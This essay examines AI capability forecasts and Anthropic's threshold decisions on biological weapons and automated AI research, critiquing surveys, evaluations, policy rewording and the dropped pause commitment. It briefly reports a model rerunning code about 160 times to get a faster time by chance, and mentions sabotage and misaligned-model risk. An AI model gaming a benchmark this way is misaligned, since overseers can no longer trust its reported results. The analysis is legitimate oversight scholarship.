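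The forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high. A precaution that breaks even at a risk of 0.1% would seem clearly worthwhile to one group and a waste of money to the other. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. Some of the narrowing came from learning from new evidence, but people also move towards a group's view when the group is wrong, and the second-round forecasts were no longer independent.

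### The record of AI forecasts

Many more forecasts of AI progress in general can be checked against outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Developments they had predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

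Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

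Forecasts over a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because companies use hacking tests to decide whether a model has become dangerous.

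These misses are weaker evidence that AI forecasters are badly calibrated than their number suggests. Todd blames much of the error on one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, and forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all turned out too low, which is closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate woefully off. That one outcome doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because about one in fourteen events with a 7% chance should happen.

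Still, the direction of the errors is clear enough to act on. A company that asks when a model will pass a test should expect it to pass sooner than its forecasters say, and should have a harder test ready. It should also ask again every few months, since forecasts over short periods have done better. Todd's results don't justify raising every estimate of harm in the same way. In the laboratory trial, forecasters who assumed that AI would exceed expectations would have been even further from the truth.

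The two records also rank forecasters differently, with superforecasters doing worst in Todd's scoring and best in the laboratory trial. Cooke's method would therefore give more weight to AI experts if a panel's organisers took their test questions from AI benchmarks, and to superforecasters if they took them from laboratory trials. Someone has to judge which kind of question is more like forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic, which depends on both the information a model provides and what a person can do with it.

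Waiting to see what happens would take far too long to answer the question. The chance of ten years without a human-caused epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten such years would therefore favor the lower estimate only slightly.

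## Anthropic's calls on biological weapons thresholds, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to help someone make a biological weapon, and under its policy that was enough to justify the stricter safeguards. It had not concluded that the model could provide such help.

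Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold covering any model able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The policy gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Anthropic promised to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The drug-weight cases suggest that the developer should bear this burden of proof.

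Anthropic calls the stricter safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include defences against theft of the model and filters, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block help with weapons.

### Why Anthropic couldn't rule out the threshold

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model, describes virology questions, long planning tasks and attempts by experts to misuse the model. It also describes a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

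Anthropic's threat modelling treated a gain of up to 2.8 times as minimal risk and a gain of five times or more as significant. A mechanical rule based on the 2.8 line would have cleared Opus 4. But each score had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so at the extremes the gain could have been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That decision went against the company's commercial interest, and the margins of error alone would justify it.

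Anthropic had loosened ASL-3 slightly on 14 May, about a week before the launch, by no longer requiring the security measures to stop sophisticated insiders. Its reason, given in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and the few employees able to steal a model would add little to that danger. This is plausible, but the change also made ASL-3 easier to meet just before Anthropic needed to meet it.

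Anthropic's cautious threshold call did not ensure that its safeguards covered everyone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic first deployed them.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

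Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released that June, reports a score of 56%. The three models before it scored between 47% and 57%. When every new model passes, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the company learns almost nothing from it.

Quick tests measure the ability that matters only indirectly, so they can mislead even before they saturate. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, while the older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Staff read the answers and found that Mythos 5's were shorter and often left out small steps that earned marks, so they decided that the lower score did not reflect a real loss of ability. This is close to a broken-leg case, because anyone with the answers and the marking guide could check the explanation.

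In another test, models try to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten pathogens, but Opus 4.8, which is weaker overall, had succeeded for seven. An equal-weight total of results like these could rank the weaker model as more dangerous.

The obvious remedy is to watch people try the work in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This was the trial whose result Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

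Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. Only nine people finished the core tasks, which is too few to tell whether the models helped a little or not at all. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, object more generally to safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to write down. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to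 build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage difficult laboratory work, but not how many others tried and failed.

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic complains that by the time a laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. This delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If an old model helped novices a great deal, a newer and stronger one probably would too, so a slow trial can show that models have crossed a threshold. But if an old model helped very little, its successors might still help a lot, so a slow trial is poorly suited to showing that the latest model is below the threshold.

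### The threshold for novel weapons

Ambiguity about the lower threshold caused few difficulties after May 2025, because Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards on its most capable models. The harder decisions concerned a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons, which Anthropic has worded in three different ways since Opus 4.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
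| What counts as help | Substantial help, such as designing novel weapons or greatly speeding up existing work | Significant help in making and deploying the weapon | Replacing a world-leading specialist, so that the team can do everything from design to deployment |
| Possible harm | Not specified | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Company's planned response | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | At least ASL-3, covering more uses |

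The February wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which also ended the company's commitment to pause and made the response to crossing a threshold less demanding. Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist well-staffed attackers, but said it could not commit to doing so alone.

The new policy also dropped the promise to treat a model as over a threshold whenever Anthropic couldn't show that it was far enough below. Anthropic must still say whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, but the policy no longer has a default for uncertain cases.

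Anthropic first applied the February wording in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Experts who tried to misuse the model found that it was very good at pulling together published research, but that it made experiments too complicated and was bad at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial where participants tried to plan a biological catastrophe, nobody using the model produced a plan without critical flaws.

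Anthropic then conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to threat actors by making them more productive in general. It had meant the threshold to refer to much greater help, like having a world-leading expert always available. It said it would probably revise the text.

Anthropic changed the biological wording seven weeks later, in version 3.3 on 26 May, explaining that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". Of the two earlier updates, version 3.1 mainly clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and version 3.2 gave a trust that helps govern the company more say over outside reviews. Version 3.4, in July, kept the new biological wording.

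The new wording defines help much more narrowly. If a model halved the time a team of skilled virologists needs to design a new pathogen, that would surely be significant help, so the model could meet the February definition. It wouldn't meet the May definition unless it also replaced a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

The new wording is broader in other ways. The threshold now covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas before the harm had to be far greater. The policy now also compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could look harmless because it was only slightly better than the last.

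Anthropic called the change a "clarification" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later. It argued that its reasons for judging earlier models to be below the threshold would also hold under the new wording. That is probably true, but it would be true of almost any higher threshold, because a model below one threshold is also below a higher one. To show that the meaning hadn't changed, Anthropic would need to argue that any model below the new threshold must also be below the old one.

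The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and says that Anthropic should have called the change a revision. "Strictly" is a slight overstatement, because the new text requires less harm. But Anthropic has cleared its models because of their scientific weaknesses, not the size of the possible harm, so the narrower part of the wording is what matters. Mowshowitz also doubts that a shortage of top virologists is the only barrier worth watching, and suspects that a well-funded state might manage with a group of second-tier virologists.

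*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* agrees that the revision raised the threshold, but questions how Anthropic applied the new version. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, reasoning that Mythos Preview was more capable and had already passed the fuller assessment. But Opus 4.8 had outperformed Mythos Preview on two of the biology tests, and the fuller assessment had used the threshold's old wording.

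### Mythos 5 and a closer call

Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model that came closest to the novel-weapons threshold. In its assessment, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that a plan like theirs would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

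Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it, and six teams are too few to measure the advantage precisely. The exercise is still the test that best matches the new wording, because it compares people who have rare expertise with people who have the model instead.

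Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Several experts said Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. It was also the best of the models tested at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, and it stayed accurate when the testers supplied misleading training data, which had made other models less accurate.

However, Mythos 5 rarely proposed approaches that reviewers considered new. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway, and its early timelines were too optimistic. Five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because, in its experience, AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tests. Nobody built any of the designs, so Anthropic could not check directly whether they would work.

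Staff used no formula to combine this evidence. They weighed a plant-disease exercise with six teams against reviewers' impressions of the model's originality, and the answer depended on how much weight they gave each. Anthropic had set benchmarks in advance for its automated tests, but it reports none for the plant-disease exercise, which turned out to matter most. It is hard to say what result would have persuaded the company that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

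The answer also depended on the policy's recent changes. In the same document, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". "Uplift" means help, so this description is very close to the February definition of a crossing. Anthropic also places the model "near the border" of the new threshold. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have found it hard to show that a model that close to a threshold was far enough below it, and would then have had to act as though the model had crossed.

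Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that pass requests for advanced biology research to a weaker model, and planned to give only vetted users access to the full biological abilities. The policy requires roughly this after a model crosses the threshold. These safeguards also fit the arithmetic of weak warnings, which favours filters that impose little burden.

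Filters do nothing, though, against someone who steals the model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated and determined state attacker could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. The new filters did not depend on whether Anthropic found that the model had crossed the threshold. But if it had declared a crossing, its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether its security met the higher standard it recommends to the industry.

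Anthropic also judged that its next model, Mythos 5.1, released in September, had not crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes how Anthropic reached that judgment and points out how much it depended on tests with human participants. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, acknowledges that models in this class have biological abilities advanced enough for people to misuse them to create dangerous weapons.

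### Correcting a bad rule or fitting the rule to the result

Anthropic says it changed the wording because it had drafted the old version badly. The best evidence for this is that the old wording was so easy to meet. By Anthropic's own account, many models already gave significant help if the text was read literally. A company trying to avoid declaring a crossing would probably not have chosen such a definition in February. The new wording also resembles an earlier version of the policy, which Anthropic quotes, about helping entry-level PhD biologists match "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The idea of replacing top experts was therefore in Anthropic's policy before Mythos 5 existed.

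The other possibility is that Anthropic fitted the rule to the result, as evaluators did in the hiring experiments when they redefined a job to suit the candidate they preferred. Anthropic first said it didn't mean the February text literally when it published the document clearing Mythos Preview, a model that would have crossed the threshold under a literal reading. In repairing the text, it could, for example, have kept speed as a criterion and set a high bar, such as cutting an expert team's work from five years to one, but it removed speed altogether. Mythos 5 is best at speeding up experts, and two weeks later that ability no longer counted towards crossing the threshold.

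Bad drafting probably explains why Anthropic changed the text, but not why the replacement leaves out help that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to restrict. The company may sincerely have been trying to write down what it had always meant, while its knowledge of what its models could do influenced which version seemed natural. The people involved might not have noticed this influence.

Dated drafts would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations. If Anthropic settled the new wording before it had results from Mythos 5, it can't have fitted the wording to them. If it changed the wording after the plant-disease exercise, suspicion would be reasonable. Outside biologists could also apply both definitions to the evidence on a dozen models without knowing which model was which. If most of the models met the February definition, it was as useless as Anthropic says. If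 only the newest one or two did, the definition was still useful when Anthropic replaced it.

Anthropic could also make the next call easier to judge by repeating the plant-disease exercise with 20 or 30 teams, giving some of them no AI, and announcing beforehand what result would count as replacing a specialist. If a later model met that standard, declaring a crossing would make Anthropic's account of the May revision much more believable, while rewriting the threshold again would make the account hard to accept.

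## Anthropic's calls on automated AI research, 2026

The threshold for automated AI research concerns Anthropic's own work. If a model could do the research that produces better models, each model might help build the next one faster, until new models arrived faster than the company could test them. Anthropic's staff can watch the model attempt this work every day, an advantage they lack with biological weapons.

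Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy set two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Crossing AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Crossing AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop thieves working for a state, which Anthropic did not have.

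### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 with research tasks meant as rule-out tests. A model that can't make a training program run faster would be little use as an AI researcher, so a low score would have been strong evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold.

| Task | Line set in advance | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI chips | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with experimental tools |
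| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 20.96 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | Score of 0.60 | 0.61 |

Anthropic concluded that most of the tests were saturated and did not rely on them for its decision. The model scored far below full marks on the last test, but a rule-out test can no longer rule out a capability once models pass its threshold, even if they could still score much higher.

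The chip task also shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it just under 200 times faster with the usual tools and more than 300 times faster with experimental ones.

The pass marks also gave conflicting results. On an easier test, meant to show whether a model could do software tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 problems, below the pass mark of 22.5. Anyone who applied each pass mark mechanically would have concluded that the model might be able to replace a researcher but couldn't reliably do these shorter engineering tasks.

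Anthropic called its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also expected, with high probability, that near-future models could cross the threshold.

### Asking the staff

Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff who worked with Opus 4.6 whether it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. This one also included others, in case the heaviest users' work was unusually easy to automate.

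Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five more optimistic people had given other answers that were inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

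The system card then gave the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Inconsistent answers are a good reason to follow up with someone, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, and this can only lower the count. Suppose one person in five had misread the question, whichever way they answered. Clarifying it with everyone would change about two of the eleven "no" answers to "yes" and one of the five "yes" answers to "no", for a total of six "yes" answers, while clarifying it only with the five who said "yes" would leave four.

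Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many "yes" answers would put a model at the threshold. It expected such a model to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas, but five out of 16 might or might not count as many. A company that picks the number after seeing the answers has the same freedom as a hiring panel that picks its weights after seeing the scores.

### METR's review

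METR examined this part of the February report at Anthropic's invitation and saw the unpublished survey questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey can't show that the relevant abilities are very unlikely.

Its most damaging criticism is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", grouped someone who put the chance at 1% with someone who put it at 49%. With "likely" counted as 60% and "already possible" as 100%, the original answers average 24% if the eleven people who chose the lowest answer all meant 1%, and 51% if they all meant 40%. Even after the follow-up, all 16 people could have put the chance at 40% and their answers would still have appeared to be unanimous evidence of safety. A cheap safeguard can be worth adding at a probability far below 1%, so a survey with this scale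 can't help decide whether to add one.

METR also doubted that staff could answer well. Its experience running randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially doubtful about staff's guesses at what a model they had barely used might do with better tools.

Other faults were smaller. Staff could see from the survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line which decision their answers would feed. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought might nudge people towards low answers. METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor problems. It also rated the selective follow-up as minor, because it saw no reason in the summaries it received to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

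But one of the five had never directly said that the threshold was unmet. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected in its original review that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". A correct summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer the question. METR left this objection out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

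METR also found a gap in the argument. Showing that a model can't replace a researcher doesn't rule out the danger, because the model might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that could speed up AI progress enormously.

Despite this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. But METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field of research.

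So the call was probably right, but the evidence Anthropic published did not establish that. The later evidence also provides a kind of outcome feedback that biological threshold calls almost never get. The staff had made a forecast about the next three months, and by May Anthropic could see whether anyone had turned Opus 4.6 into a replacement researcher. A company could score such forecasts to learn which forecasters to trust.

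METR's independence was limited because the terms of this pilot let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything from the text, but METR wants future agreements to let a company withhold only sensitive details.

### Mythos Preview and the bend in the trend

Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day the company gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The policy replaced both research thresholds. The new threshold for automated research applied when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic therefore never applied the old entry-level-researcher threshold, which it had expected the next models to cross, to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had begun work on the policy a year earlier, so it can't have started the rewrite because of this model, but it had known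 since at least early February that the old threshold was close.

Anthropic used a new measurement for the new threshold. It combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single number for each model, plotted the numbers against time, and divided the slope of the recent part of the line by the slope of the earlier part. A ratio of 2 would mean capability was rising twice as fast as before.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent part began. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so its position on the line was uncertain. Still, a mechanical rule that flagged any ratio above 2 would have triggered for at least one of the starting points Anthropic tried.

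Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, which concerns acceleration caused by AI, not by more staff or computing power. Version 3.1 of the policy, issued in early April, made explicit that a doubling counts only if it comes from automating research. The February wording had already implied this by referring to what "a model could" do. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend.

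Anthropic's most direct argument was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic could not publish the details without revealing its research methods, though it gave some outside reviewers more information. If the interviews are accurate, this is a good argument. But outsiders have to take it largely on trust, and researchers may not be the best judges of how much of an advance was their own work.

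Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects only past progress. Mythos Preview can't have sped up its own creation, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This is true, but it also makes the measurement less useful as reassurance. A straight line would show only that the earlier models had not caused a doubling, and the newest one could still cause one.

The third reason concerned productivity. Staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic argued that the pace of progress rises much more slowly than productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling that pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw.

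Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, the power is log 2 ÷ log 40, or 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies the rate of progress by 4 to the power 0.19, or about 1.3. If the power were 0.5 instead, the same fourfold gain would double progress and the model would be at the threshold. The call therefore depends heavily on this power, which is hard to estimate, and on staff reports of the kind METR had just warned about.

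Finally, Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but turned out to be smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that following up only on the positive claims introduces some bias. This repeats the survey's flaw, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had underrated.

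Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of better scaffolding. This time Anthropic did not follow up with them, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. At most five of 18 gave a worrying answer, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic described the new model as a striking leap. Either the leap didn't matter for this question, or the answers depended more on how people interpreted the question than on the model.

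In the end Anthropic relied mainly on daily experience. Its Responsible Scaling Officer talked to staff, watched their work, and judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult to make legible", and published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to get a faster time by chance. No competent researcher would do that, but examples of failures can't show how often the model succeeds.

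In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, where Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same. But they also found that the model tested its ideas too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They found the project unusually easy to automate because the model could check its progress quickly.

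Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model", which seems right given this evidence. Replacing senior researchers is a demanding standard, and people who work with a model all day should notice if the model meets it. They could more easily miss a model that makes the whole company much faster but can't replace anyone.

### The August report

By the time of Anthropic's second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026, its models were writing a "large majority" of the code going into its products, according to a news item carried by the trading platform Webull. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before, because its best task-based tests were saturated. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in the February report.

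The claim "not yet twice as fast" compares Anthropic's actual speed with its speed without AI, which nobody can observe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also describes Anthropic's new test, CoBench, in which a model tries to find the causes of technical problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to take over from its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

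These figures understate how much of the work the models can do, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. If, hypothetically, those made up half of the original set, Model 2 could diagnose about 81% of all the problems. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research. The test is useful mainly because scores can still rise and because Anthropic named a threshold before any model reached it. Mowshowitz agrees that the models can't yet replace the researchers, but thinks they are a good part of the way there and that their progress matters more than whether they have reached that point.

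Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic intended to keep Model 2 inside the company and was not broadly slowing its development work. Keeping a model from the public protects against misuse by customers, but not against the danger of automated research, which begins with the company's own use of the model.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

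Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. Under the old version, a model that crossed AI R&D-5 or the threshold for novel weapons would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought such models might well arrive within about two years, and Karnofsky has said he saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to much the same effect.

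Karnofsky therefore felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call. He adds that the company prepared for the higher security level with none of the urgency it had brought to ASL-3, because the goal seemed out of reach. Staff could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon.

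His account deserves weight because he was there and because the admission is awkward for a company's own adviser. But he was also the main advocate of the change that his account supports, and he reports pressure on the assessors without identifying any finding that it altered.

Anthropic gave a different main reason in the policy itself. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and put the strongest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic published its own goals in a roadmap. These are "not hard commitments", but it promised to grade itself on them publicly and to issue a Risk Report every three to six months.

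Karnofsky goes further and argues that a lone pause would probably backfire. When Anthropic can no longer show that a model is safe, it usually can't show that the model is dangerous either, as it had already found in biology. A company that stopped at that point would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He allows that a pause might be right in some situation, but doesn't believe anyone can define that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

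Critics reply that a promise matters most when keeping it is inconvenient. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why it shouldn't. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, or nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them while a decision is pending. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far.

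Anthropic's collective-action argument answers part of this objection by explaining why a company might reasonably refuse to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust the company to say when the danger has arrived.

### Whether a heavy consequence restrains the assessors

The two sides disagree about how people respond to an automatic consequence they would rather avoid. Critics expect it to hold them to a decision they made when they were thinking clearly. Karnofsky expects them to avoid it by finding that the model is below the threshold. Federal prosecutors did something similar when the weight of a drug determined the sentence, although they wanted the weight to be above the threshold.

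A simple calculation supports Karnofsky's position when the company does its own assessing. A heavier consequence makes an admission less likely unless the penalty for a false denial grows with it. For example, a firm that cares only about money might think there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and a 10% chance that outsiders would discover a false denial, which would cost it $20 billion. Denial then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.1 × $20 billion, or $1 billion. The firm will admit a crossing if the consequence is a $50 million filter, but not if it is a $30 billion pause. Even if exposure were certain, the expected cost of denial would be only $10 billion, so the firm would still deny a crossing to avoid the pause.

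People at Anthropic care about more than money, so the company's past decisions matter more than the sum at stake. In May 2025 Anthropic declared that it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the lower biological threshold. The required safeguards were expensive but achievable, and Karnofsky believes the policy is why Anthropic built such strong filters. The company never declared a crossing that would have forced it to pause. Karnofsky would predict this pattern, but it would also have occurred if no model had yet been dangerous enough to require a pause.

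The February policy change allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The sabotage threshold in version 3.0 is a reworded AI R&D-4, similar in spirit, and mainly requires Anthropic to publish an account of the risk. Anthropic had not found that any model reached AI R&D-4 under the old wording, but it readily accepted that Mythos Preview had reached the new threshold, and thought that several earlier models had too. In later documents it also openly acknowledged falling confidence, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, found that they disclosed alarming facts Anthropic could have withheld.

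This fits the idea that a lighter consequence allows more honest findings. But Anthropic changed the wording and the consequence at the same time, so nobody can tell which change made the difference.

The Opus 4.6 survey is harder to square with Karnofsky's explanation. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold required a written safety case, not a pause, and Anthropic had already promised to write one for every model stronger than Opus 4.5 so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment of capability. The company had little to lose by declaring the threshold crossed, yet it asked a slanted question and rechecked only the unwelcome answers. It then repeated the claim that no participant believed the threshold was met in a Risk Report published under its new policy, when no threshold required a pause. In May, as the previous section described, Anthropic also narrowed its definition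 of help with novel weapons, again with no pause at stake.

So the threat of a pause can't be the only thing that biases an assessment. People may believe that their model is safe and see no need to question answers that agree with them. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold also brings bad publicity and worries customers, whatever the policy requires. Removing the threat of a pause therefore reduces only one source of pressure.

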